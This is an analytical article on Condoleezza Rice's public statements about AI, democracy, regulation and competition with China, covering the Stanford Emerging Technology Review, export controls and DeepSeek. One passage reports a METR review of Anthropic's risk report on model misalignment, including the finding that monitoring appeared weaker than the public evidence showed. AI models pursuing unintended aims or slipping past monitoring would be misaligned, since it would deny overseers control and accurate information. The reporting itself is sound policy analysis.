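# Condoleezza Rice's public statements on artificial intelligence and national security

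## Rice's role and the record of what she has said

Condoleezza Rice is a former US secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford University. Since 2020 she has argued that democracies, and in practice the United States, should build advanced AI before authoritarian states do. She wants the government to impose few rules on the technology and to keep funding university research. She trusts a democracy with AI chiefly because reporters and elected representatives can expose what goes wrong.

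Rice usually discusses AI as the leading example of a wider group of "frontier" or "transformational" technologies, which also includes synthetic biology, robotics and space. Frontier AI is a narrower term for the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that produces them. That work requires a great deal of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and Rice says universities have trouble keeping up with companies in this work.

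Rice came to AI policy from the study of the Soviet Union. According to her biography on the website of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR), the yearly report she co-chairs, she joined the Stanford faculty in 1981 and handled Soviet and East European affairs on George H. W. Bush's National Security Council staff from 1989 to 1991. She was Stanford's provost, its chief budget and academic officer, from 1993 to 1999. Under George W. Bush she served as national security adviser from 2001 to 2005 and then as secretary of state until January 2009. She became director of the Hoover Institution in September 2020. The same biography lists her as a board member of C3.ai, an AI software company.

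### The Stanford Emerging Technology Review

All three of Rice's degrees are in political science, and she makes no claim to technical expertise. At the first launch of SETR, a Stanford report that explains ten fields of technology to policymakers, she said that at Hoover "we actually don't do the technology. We just talk about it," according to the transcript that accompanies Hoover Institution's *The Stanford Emerging Tech Review* (2023). She uses SETR to fill that gap by drawing on the scientists who work in those fields.

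The idea for the project came from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Hoover political scientist Amy Zegart recalled at the Hoover Institution's Washington launch in January 2024 that Warner had visited Stanford around the start of 2022 and asked how the university was thinking about emerging technology. Hoover arranged for him to spend a day with scientists. Rice said at a Hoover event in June 2025 that he came out of it asking how he was supposed to keep up when everything was changing so fast. Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, then invited about a dozen professors to each of two lunches to find out whether they cared about policy. They did, and Widom and Zegart now co-chair the project with Rice.

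Rice described the project's working method in Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*, a podcast interview. A council of faculty members tells Hoover what is on the frontier of each field, and Hoover's people ask what that means for national security, productivity, education or drug discovery. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who sits on the council, sometimes jokingly asks Rice whether she means "the six-week frontier," because AI moves that fast. That pace is a problem for a yearly report. Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* reports that John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the project, warned at the outset that an annual volume would not be enough.

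Each of the ten main chapters in Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) covers a field's basics, recent developments, possible future developments, and policy considerations. Two more chapters discuss themes common to the fields and apply the material to areas such as economic growth and health. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Hoover, edits the report. The editors favor breadth over depth and tell readers to treat the report as an introductory course.

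There have been three editions, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Zegart counted 75 faculty members, 20 postdocs and more than a dozen undergraduates as contributors by the first launch. By the second, she counted 100 faculty members in 40 departments and institutes, and the Hoover Institution gives similar figures for the third. The contents have stayed broadly similar. The 2026 edition has a separate chapter on quantum technologies but none on lasers, which were on the earlier list, and the number of cross-cutting themes has risen from 12 to 15.

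Most of the growth since 2025 seems to be in outreach. Widom said at the first launch that she had to learn that members of Congress do not take a long paper home, read it at night and come back with questions. So the SETR team goes to them. In the year before the 2026 edition, its experts briefed senior officials in the White House, Congress, federal departments and the intelligence agencies, and ran bootcamps for congressional staff. Senators from both parties have spoken at every Washington launch. All of this comes from Hoover's own accounts, and a list of meetings does not show whether they influenced any law. In January 2026 Widom said that about 95 percent of the questions she got in Washington were about AI, up from about a third two years earlier.

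SETR makes no policy recommendations. Rice restated this rule at the Capitol launch on January 28, 2026. According to the Hoover Institution, she said the report was about understanding the technologies and that this understanding would lead to better policy.

The rule is less strict than it sounds. The project starts from the premise that American leadership in innovation matters, which is already a position. Some of the 2026 takeaways are also very close to advice. The editors write that materials science requires new funding mechanisms, and that without "swift and ambitious actions" the United States risks losing its sovereignty in biotechnology. A legislator can tell from this which policies to favor, even though the editors don't name a bill.

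Rice goes much further when she speaks for herself. At the January 2026 launch, she added that the United States needs to lead in these technologies. In Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024), she told the audience that officials should learn about the technology before they regulate it, and that the government should avoid rules that slow American progress. Her own views are hardest to separate from SETR's findings in a Fox News op-ed that she and Zegart signed in early 2025. They attribute four trends to SETR and use them to argue for more federal funding for fundamental research, meaning research done to understand something, with no product in mind.

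SETR's editors don't always agree with Rice, either. She often talks about winning a race, but Lin said at the first launch that "winning isn't winning anymore," because the lead in a technology will now pass back and forth. The 2026 edition similarly warns that national monopolies on technology are getting harder to maintain. Rice partly concedes this when she says that the frontier keeps moving. It would still be a mistake to treat her statements and SETR's findings as interchangeable.

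### The statements and how far to trust them

Her main public statements on AI run as follows.

- June 30, 2020: Hoover Institution's *Ensuring America's Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an online event with Fei-Fei Li on guiding AI by American values.
- September 29, 2020: opening remarks to a Hoover Institution conference on China and digital authoritarianism.
- November 14, 2023: first SETR launch, at Stanford, with a conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen about excessive caution toward technology.
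- December 2023: a briefing for journalists at Stanford, where, Axios reported, she warned against regulating too soon.
- July 19, 2024: Aspen Security Forum panel with executives from Microsoft and OpenAI, on AI and democracy.
- Early 2025: the Fox News op-ed with Zegart, on research funding and DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose cheap AI model had just rattled American markets.
- February 14, 2025: a television interview on the need to beat China, which Coggins (2025), in *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*, wrote up for Fox News.
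- February 25, 2025: second SETR launch, at the Dirksen Senate Office Building, which Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) announced as a panel on seizing opportunities and limiting risks.
- 2025: a letter to Hoover's donors. Rice, in *Letter From Condoleezza Rice*, told them that authoritarian forces would fill the void if America and its allies did not lead.
- June 16, 2025: launch of Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator, the program that runs SETR, with a defense of university research.
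- July 16, 2025: Big Technology Podcast's *Condoleezza Rice* (2025), on chip controls, university funding and immigrant talent.
- November 7, 2025: Stanford Engineering's 300th podcast episode, The Future of Everything's *The future of emerging technologies* (2025), on light regulation, China and universities.
- January 28, 2026: third SETR launch, at the US Capitol, on accountability in democracies and autocracies.
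- No later than June 5, 2026: a talk to financial executives at INSITE 2026, an event of the bank BNY, on the AI contest with China. Funds Society (2026) gives no date for the talk but had its report online by then.
- July 14, 2026: Aspen Security Forum's *The State of the World 2026* (2026), a panel on foreign policy in which she discussed China as a technological peer.

The transcripts of Rice's remarks vary in quality. The Stanford Engineering transcript is the best because it is complete and time-stamped, with the hesitations left in. Hoover's transcripts are usable but contain errors in names, and the one from the 2023 launch gives SETR as "CDER" throughout. The 2024 Aspen transcript gives Fei-Fei Li's name as "faith Ali," and the sentence containing that error is partly garbled.

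The 2026 Aspen transcript is labeled as machine-generated with eight human edits, but it needed more. At one point Rice appears to say that deindustrialization caused by Chinese economic policy "is not Ronald Reagan," and the next sentence makes it fairly clear that she meant Donald Trump. Her general meaning is easy to follow in both Aspen transcripts, but verbatim quotations from them call for some caution.

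The source for the BNY talk is a trade-press report, Funds Society's *Condoleezza Rice warns that the AI race between the United States and China will define the world order* (2026), which mixes paraphrase with a few quotations. Much of it matches what she had said on the Stanford podcast, including her remark that DeepSeek stunned security experts but surprised no AI scientists, which makes the report more believable. Funds Society also reports that she proposed a framework among AI developers, infrastructure companies and the federal government to prevent "an AI 9/11," but it is the only source for both the phrase and the proposal.

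### The September 2020 remarks

Rice made her first substantial statement on the subject in her first month as director of the Hoover Institution, when she opened a four-day online conference on the Chinese government's use of AI and other advanced technology. She argued that China's use of this technology was a far greater challenge than Soviet military ambition had ever been. Hoover published a summary with quotations.

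Rice began by saying that the Soviet economy could not support the country's military ambitions around the world and that the country took little part in world trade. Americans had thought it was a military giant when it was in fact "a technological midget." The United States won because of its values, she said, but also because the Soviet Union's technological deficit eventually caught up with it.

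Hoover's summary adds that the Soviet Union made up 1 percent of "international GDP" in the 1980s. That can't be right as a share of world output, since the usual estimates are several times higher. The figure may refer to trade. At the Aspen Security Forum in 2026, Rice made the same point with a different number, saying that international trade never accounted for more than 4 percent of Soviet GDP. Her argument doesn't depend on the figure, because a large economy can still be backward and closed.

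Unlike the Soviet Union, China grew rich through trade with the countries it now challenges. Rice recalled that ever since Deng Xiaoping's market reforms, Americans had hoped that commerce and a growing middle class would bring Chinese citizens more rights, and perhaps a more liberal political system. Robert Zoellick, her deputy at the State Department, expressed this hope in 2005 when he said that China should become a "responsible stakeholder" in the economic order that was enriching it. Instead, by her account, Beijing used its new wealth and its access to American technology to build high-tech surveillance of its own citizens, including the Uyghur minority. Its military also grew more capable, and more assertive in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. China now has an economy that can pay for its ambitions and a determination to lead in technology itself, both of which the Soviet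 Union lacked.

Rice helped shape the policy whose failure she was describing. She said in Aspen in 2026 that she had very much favored admitting China to the World Trade Organization, and asked what else anyone could have done with 1.4 billion people. She also repeated the Soviet comparison there almost word for word, and stated a consequence that the 2020 summary only implies. Washington could treat security and trade as separate matters with the Soviet Union, but it can't with China, which is a technological peer and a supplier as well as a rival. For example, the F-35 fighter needs rare-earth magnets that, she said, only China makes.

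In the rest of her 2020 remarks, Rice discussed how governments use technology. She thought people in Silicon Valley assumed innovation always does good. She regards technology as neutral, and said democratic values and institutions should constrain it, with room for ethics, individual liberty and privacy. She argued that the Chinese Communist Party works without those limits, which lets it "dream big," and that it has built a surveillance state that leaves people nowhere to hide. She said it wants to export that way of governing and to interfere in the politics of democracies.

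She conceded that this freedom from constraint gives authoritarian governments a strategic advantage. She argued that Americans should not copy it but should work with other free peoples to win the technology race, because the winner will have "a leg up on shaping the international system."

Her emphasis has changed since 2020. In Hoover's summary of her remarks that year, constraints on technology seem to be a burden that democracies should accept for the sake of their values. By 2024 she was citing congressional hearings, investigative reporters and whistleblowers as the reason to want a democracy in the lead, while warning that it should not slow itself down with regulation. The change may be smaller than it looks, since a short summary is weak evidence of what she left out in 2020.

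## Why she wants a democracy to lead, and why she favors light regulation

Rice's argument for American leadership in AI has hardly changed since 2024. She has never set it out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. AI will cause harms that nobody can foresee.
2. In a democracy, reporters, congressional hearings and whistleblowers will expose those harms.
3. The Chinese government would hide them, as she says it did with COVID.
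4. Only the United States and China can realistically lead.
5. Heavy regulation would slow the United States and leave China free to catch up.

She concludes that the United States should "run hard and run fast" and that its government should regulate with a "light touch," as she put it on the Stanford Engineering podcast.

Rice starts her case for speed with unforeseeable harm, which is odd because people who want AI development to slow down start there too. She differs from them in her confidence that an open society will catch its mistakes, so most of her argument depends on that confidence.

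### The nuclear and COVID comparisons

At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2024, Rice asked the audience to imagine that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union had won the nuclear race. She then turned to openness, saying that an AI failure would draw scrutiny in America but "I can guarantee you that won't happen in Beijing."

The thought experiment is persuasive about power, since hardly anyone would have wanted Hitler or Stalin to have the only atomic bombs. It supports the point about openness much less, because the US government hid the Manhattan Project from the public and nearly all of Congress. Doctors working for the project injected hospital patients with plutonium. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified some of the patients in 1993. A free press did expose the harm, but nearly fifty years late, long after the four-year American monopoly on the bomb had ended.

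COVID fits her argument better. Rice told Fox News in February 2025 that China would have no guardrails for AI and would "treat it like they did COVID." Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the virus, which is the kind of concealment she has in mind.

But the virus still reached countries with a free press. Similarly, an American lead in AI won't stop the country in second place from building systems that could harm people in other countries. The best reply on Rice's behalf is that the leader encounters new dangers first and can warn everyone else. That works only if the leader publishes what it finds and the follower listens, and a race discourages both.

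In 2024, Rice still counted Britain among the countries that could lead in AI. By 2026, according to Funds Society, she was calling AI a two-horse race. That fairly describes where the most capable models come from now, though a few private companies build them. It also leaves out the possibility that the United States and China agree on limits.

The 2026 edition of SETR, a Stanford University report, also compares political systems, but on how well they innovate. Its editors credit democracies with the rule of law, a free flow of ideas and people, and room for researchers to fail without persecution. They credit authoritarian governments with the ability to keep money and attention on a chosen field for years, and they note that Chinese AI developers can use personal data on a far broader scale. The comparison doesn't cover which system will find out sooner that an invention is doing damage,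 and Rice's argument depends on that. The editors also say that a country that moves too slowly can lose the advantages of being first, while one that moves too fast can provoke a backlash, as happened with genetically modified organisms in Europe.

### Does scrutiny reach inside the labs?

Events in the autumn of 2026 were a good test of the case for light regulation. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening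 its controls. Coxon's resignation set off a sudden run of calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

This is close to what Rice predicted. Insiders spoke up, the press carried their warnings, and powerful people had to respond. It's hard to picture the same thing happening at a Chinese lab.

A resignation, though, warns the public without giving it much evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, saw more of the evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, but called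 the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So an outside group did gain access, and it published its criticism. But a reporter or congressional aide who read only the public report would have formed too favorable a view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside the labs. Rice wants little regulation, but these rules would give the reporters and committees she has in mind much more information.

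### Harms that nobody can undo

Exposing a mistake helps most when people can still fix it. Rice gave an example at Aspen in 2024, saying that the six-foot distancing rule during COVID turned out not to be scientific. Americans learned this later and could drop the rule. If an AI system helped someone release a deadly pathogen, or if people could no longer shut a system down, a hearing the following year would do little good.

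Rice takes the stakes seriously. Fox News quotes her on the "existential nature of these transformational technologies," and on the Stanford podcast she said that human beings "still wanna be in charge." Her reply to the objection would presumably be that if America held back, the same danger would arise in Beijing, with less warning. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants the United States to stop alone, but a weaker one to anyone who wants narrow rules. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would restrict only development that could lead to "serious and irreversible harms," and would keep any slowdown small. The writers share Rice's worry that the government will regulate badly, and they are unsure whether slowing down is worthwhile.

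Racing may also make developers less careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American developers who increasingly think they may soon need to slow down, though none is in a position to do so alone. Rice said on the Stanford podcast that the only way to avoid surprises is to innovate rapidly. Her argument has some merit, because a comfortable lead over China could leave time for caution. But the companies Axios describes are also racing each other, and preferring democracy to autocracy doesn't justify American companies doing that at full speed.

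### Educating lawmakers first

Rice may once have been more open to early rules. In June 2023 she spoke by video to winners of a student journalism award. Lwowski, one of the winners, wrote in a local newspaper that Rice wanted scientists to work out which regulations could prevent problems from the start. This is a reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence.

A year later at Aspen, she took the other side. Teresa Hutson of Microsoft said her company had called for regulation, though not by fifty separate states, and that everyone could agree to ban fake sexual images of teenage girls, for example. Rice advised the companies to be careful what they asked for, because "regulators will regulate, even if they don't understand what they're regulating." She wanted to educate officials first because she thought Congress and the executive branch had a poor grasp of where AI was going, and that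 the developers couldn't tell them either.

But this education may never end. Leicht and Singer (2026) say in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. If the frontier moves every six weeks, as Fei-Fei Li joked, no legislator will ever be up to date. Rice accepts that "regulation will come," as she told Fox News, but she hasn't said how much officials need to know first.

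In her defense, a senator can learn enough to avoid a foolish law without following every new model. Some government work also produces the missing knowledge. On the same panel, Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the AI Safety Institute because it could give everyone a common, scientific way to measure risks.

Rice also worried that America would innovate while Europe regulated. In 2024 she proposed more dialogue with European democracies. In February 2025 she praised Vice President JD Vance's speech against excessive regulation and called some of Europe's regulatory impulses "really troubling."

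Makanju had already given a reason to think that light regulation at home could make this split worse. She pointed out that the United States was not leading on rules, so companies would face different systems around the world. She said this made it important for Washington to lead. If it doesn't, American companies that sell abroad will have to follow rules other governments wrote.

Even an administration that shared Rice's preference for light regulation had trouble sticking to it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (May 2026) complained that the White House seemed to be retreating from a light-touch framework only a couple of months old, and that some officials wanted to regulate AI like a drug.

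### The proposal to prevent "an AI 9/11"

The framework Rice proposed in her BNY talk to prevent "an AI 9/11" sounds like a different idea. According to Funds Society, it would align the companies' interests with the federal government's without slowing innovation.

The report does not specify what sort of attack or accident she had in mind, whether companies would have to take part, what they would have to tell the government, or who could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model.

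Her other remarks on 9/11 give some idea of what she might mean. On a Hoover Institution podcast in mid-2025, she said that before Pearl Harbor the United States had "strategic warning," because it knew relations with Japan were tense, whereas 9/11 seemed to come without warning. Some intelligence had mentioned airplanes, but officials assumed terrorists would hijack one and hold it on the ground.

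A framework built on that lesson would presumably pool information. Data center owners might notice strange uses of computing power, developers might notice misuse of their models, and intelligence agencies might know who was behind it. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins, drew a similar lesson for AI in House testimony quoted by Gizmodo, in which he blamed the government's failure to "connect information scattered across institutional seams." But by Rice's distinction, AI looks more like Pearl Harbor, because researchers and company leaders have been giving strategic warning for years.

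Her experience after 9/11 also illustrates democratic accountability and its limits. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission questioned her in public about an intelligence brief that President Bush had received a little over a month before the attacks. The Chinese government probably wouldn't question a senior official in public like this. But the hearing came more than two years after the attacks, which killed about 3,000 people.

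Her view changed a little with this proposal. Until then she had mostly talked about finding out what went wrong, but here she wanted to prevent a disaster. She called for minimal regulation in the same talk, so she probably had voluntary cooperation in mind. If companies and agencies cooperated in private, they might prevent some disasters while telling reporters and the public less.

The reported framework also has no role for China. The gap is noticeable because Rice said on the Hoover podcast that on 9/11 American officials made sure Vladimir Putin knew US forces were going on alert, to avoid a spiral of alerts.

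### The calls to pace AI development

People inside the AI companies were asking for much more. In early June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that a temporary slowdown could give governments and researchers time, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026). They warned that a slowdown would be harder to verify than traditional arms control.

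On July 14, Rice told the Aspen Security Forum that America's answer to China's growing ability to innovate was to "run faster and run harder." Two weeks later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,200 had signed within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). Amodei and other chief executives made their own calls in September. Amodei's November plan included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Searches turned up no response from Rice to the statement, the calls, or the plan.

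Amodei starts from a premise very close to Rice's. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Amodei thinks the United States can use some of its lead to make AI safer. Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, replies that making AI safe will take many years and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

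Others support Rice's position on this point. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an argument that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies would mostly obey the rules. President Trump has also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

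TechRadar reported that China called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic." That fits poorly with the claim that Beijing is eager for limits, though China could want a treaty and still distrust a plan from American companies. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to raise the subject in their September talks. Rice has a good reason to oppose a joint slowdown if the two countries can't check what each other is doing, but her case is much weaker if they can, because slowing down together then need not help China.

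### Disinformation and distrust

Rice worries less than many people about AI and elections. Asked at Aspen in 2024 whether citizens had ever faced a tougher environment for making informed decisions, she said they had, and warned against overstating the problem. "Technology is rarely the cause of a problem," she said, though it can make one worse. Stalin sought out disaffected groups inside democracies, and in the 1920s and 1930s he campaigned among African Americans, who had many grievances. She thinks foreign trolls now succeed by exploiting the same kind of disaffection, so a country has to work on its divisions as well as its technology.

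Social divisions explain political propaganda better than they explain fraud. In 2023 Rice described a deepfake of a friend of hers who consulted for the Ukrainian government. Whoever made it was trying to get information about Ukrainian military movements. A trick like that works because officials trust the person they think they are talking to, so healing social divisions wouldn't stop it.

She also regards public skepticism as a defense against lies. Americans are "natural skeptics," she said in 2024, and she didn't want to live in a world where people trusted everything they heard. A few minutes later she said that the first thing people hear is what sticks, which makes skepticism seem a weaker defense. She concluded that it is better to stop a lie before it spreads, and she praised technology companies for working on this.

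Funds Society reports that by 2026 Rice was calling Americans' skepticism of AI a troubling trend. She blamed a narrative that AI destroys jobs, uses too much energy and threatens people. She told a story about a friend's 11-year-old daughter who was polite to her chatbot so that it would remember her kindly when the machines came. The friend may well have been Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who told nearly the same story about his own daughter at a March 2026 event with Rice, according to the Hoover Institution (2026).

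Americans are wary of AI. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent distrusted AI somewhat or fully. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who grew more skeptical about its effect on jobs, among other things.

A bad narrative can't be the whole explanation. At the same March event, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson cited a study in which employment was falling among workers aged 22 to 26 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Some of the most alarming warnings come from people who build the technology. Rice does take the fear about jobs seriously. She agreed with the other panelists that the country needs better job training, and told the BNY audience that companies should use AI to make the same number of people more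 productive.

Trust in government probably matters too. People feel better about AI when they expect governments and companies to handle it responsibly, according to an opinion article in The Manila Times (2026). In the 2026 AI Index, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. More rules might not reassure them, since people who distrust the government may also distrust its rules. But such low trust makes light regulation a risky way to win the public over. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. Rice wants all three,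 but has said much less about how to calm the public than about the other two.

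## China's progress, export controls and the spread of AI models

Rice's views on how to compete with China have changed more than her reasons for competing. In July 2024 she thought a lack of chips was keeping China out of generative AI. Two years later she told the Aspen Security Forum that "we can't export control our way out of it." Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced AI chips.

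### Why Cold War controls fit China badly

Rice's reason draws on her contrast between China and the Soviet Union, which had a huge military but little trade or advanced technology. She said in 2026 that keeping the Soviets at bay technologically "wasn't that hard." During the Cold War, Western governments kept common lists of goods that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. The companies lost few sales because Moscow bought little from them anyway. Moscow also had few ways to retaliate.

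China trades on a huge scale, so an export ban shuts American companies out of a large market and leaves it to their Chinese competitors. Beijing can also retaliate, for example by withholding rare-earth magnets. And a ban only delays a country that can invent its own replacement. Rice said it was now old-fashioned to see China as a mere copier that stole intellectual property and took ideas home from American universities.

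The moderator mentioned that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wanted to ship some of its most advanced products to China. Rice replied that the two largest economies will trade with each other and that complete decoupling is "nuts, to use a technical term." She wanted the government to handle "truly strategic" areas separately, and had some sympathy for people who worry that controls hurt American competitiveness. But she didn't say whether Nvidia's best chips count as truly strategic, which is the main question in the debate over export controls.

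### From denying chips to buying time

The current chip controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Chris McGuire, who worked on them in the Biden White House, explained their design on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. Five companies, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. Since nobody can make an advanced chip without some American technology, Washington claims authority over all advanced chips, including those that foreign companies design and build. The first Trump administration used this rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker, and the Biden administration extended it to all of China.

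In July 2024, Rice thought the export controls were working. She said at the Aspen Security Forum that the Chinese "can't do generative AI, because they've been denied the chip to do it," but that they would eventually catch up. She also expected the Communist Party to slow its own developers by insisting that models reflect Xi Jinping's thought.

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Soon afterwards, Rice and Zegart wrote in their op-ed *China's DeepSeek AI escalates fight to innovate* that experts disagreed about whether the company had stockpiled its chips or got around the export controls. They called the moment "game on, not game over." In November 2025, Rice joked on the Stanford Engineering podcast that national security people like her love export controls, but said that against China they are "only good for a little while." She wanted the government to control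 what it can and must, without assuming that this would determine the future.

Funds Society reports that in her 2026 talk to BNY's financial executives, Rice still gave the chip restrictions part of the credit for the American lead. So she has gone from expecting export controls to keep China out of generative AI to expecting them to delay its progress. This change gives policymakers little guidance, because someone who thinks controls delay China might well want stricter ones to delay it longer.

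### What DeepSeek is evidence of

DeepSeek is Rice's main example of the limits of controls. She says it stunned security experts but not AI scientists, who had been reading the academic papers. But McGuire says it didn't surprise him or many of the officials who had spent a lot of time on the controls, because in early 2025 a developer could still build a good model with relatively few chips. They had expected the controls to hurt more as training got more expensive. He said this more than a year after the event, so it may reflect hindsight. But if he is right about how the controls were meant to work, one good Chinese model in 2025 doesn't show that they failed.

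Rice also cites DeepSeek as evidence of how strong Chinese research has become. According to Funds Society, she told the BNY audience that none of the company's scientists had studied outside China. Research published by her own institution shows that this is wrong. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They used OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, to trace each person's institutional affiliations over time.

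They found institutional records for 201 of the 223. Of those, 111 (55 percent) had only belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 (24 percent) had belonged to an American one at some point. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States. A core group of 31 people worked on all five papers. OpenAlex had records for 28 of them, half of whom had spent part of their careers outside China.

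Rice had given the correct figure in her 2025 letter to Hoover's donors, where she wrote that over half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China. Either she exaggerated a year later or Funds Society misreported her.

The study's numbers are less reliable than they look. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and a catalog like OpenAlex can merge their records. The study's list of American institutions includes some unlikely places to find people who build language models, such as a children's hospital, a fuel cell company and ORCID, which issues ID numbers to researchers. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, while profiles of him describe a career spent in China. Mistakes like these would mostly add foreign ties that don't exist, so the homegrown share may be higher than 55 percent. But "none" would be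 true only if the catalog were wrong about all 90 researchers with a foreign tie.

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only in China, and 80 had American ties. Only ten of the 31 core researchers were in the China-only group, so DeepSeek's core team seems less homegrown than the rest. The overall share is still "more than half", which is enough for Rice's argument. Chip controls don't stop people trained in Beijing from having good ideas, and neither would keeping Chinese students out of American universities.

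The papers' dates also show that her 2024 claim was wrong when she made it. Three of the five came out before she spoke at Aspen that July, but Rice, like others in national security, had apparently not been reading them. In one, from June 2024, DeepSeek reported a coding model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on programming tasks.

### Copying by distillation

DeepSeek became a more awkward example in September 2026, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a developer that wants its model to be good at physics can put thousands of problems to an American model and train on the answers, instead of paying physicists to write them. In their joint advisory, the agencies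 grant that the technique is legitimate and useful in research, but say the Chinese companies used proxies and shared accounts that broke the American companies' terms of use. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement," and say DeepSeek used it to train both R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on.

Rice told the BNY audience that it is a mistake to think everything China does is copying, and she may still be right. DeepSeek's papers describe real engineering, including a design that the company said cut training costs by 42.5 percent from one model to the next. Rice and Zegart also noted in their op-ed that American researchers were already reverse engineering R1, which suggests it contained something new to them. But if the agencies are right, part of what stunned the security experts came from American models, and DeepSeek is much weaker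 evidence of independent Chinese progress than Rice makes it out to be.

Distillation is also a problem for Rice's advice to run faster, because Chinese developers can train better models on the outputs of each better American model that the public can use. McGuire thinks American labs may still pull ahead as AI helps them build AI, but he expects distillation to give Chinese developers some of the same gains. Speed alone may therefore add less to the American lead than Rice hopes, unless American companies get better at identifying who is using their models.

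### Huawei and the case for diffusion

Instead of relying on export controls, Rice favors diffusion, the spread and everyday use of a country's AI models at home and abroad. She wants American models "all over the world," and compares the situation to 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. On the Stanford podcast, she said Washington had kept Huawei out of its closest security partners, such as Japan, Australia and European countries. Much of the rest of the world bought Huawei's equipment. She expects a company that built a country's 5G network to have a head start on 6G, and she doesn't want to repeat the mistake with AI.

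Most of the Chinese models she worries about are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. She said on the podcast that Chinese models cost less, use less energy and were appearing in many places where American ones were not. By 2026, according to Funds Society, she was naming two Chinese advantages: the worldwide spread of these cheap models and how quickly China puts AI to use.

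That speed matters more when the technical gap is small. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones in 2026. He argued that a country could close a gap of that size by building AI into its businesses and armed forces more quickly. McGuire answered that nobody could close a gap of 18 to 24 months this way, and that he wanted controls strict enough to create one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on goals other than the most capable model partly to government policy and partly to constraints on its industry. One constraint is a shortage of chips, so the export controls may have encouraged the strategy that now worries Rice.

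Rice has mostly talked about the use of Chinese models in other countries, but American companies use them too. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation on November 20 that found Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees attributed this wide use to the models' low cost, easy customization and performance close to that of the best models. They also found that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete at that price.

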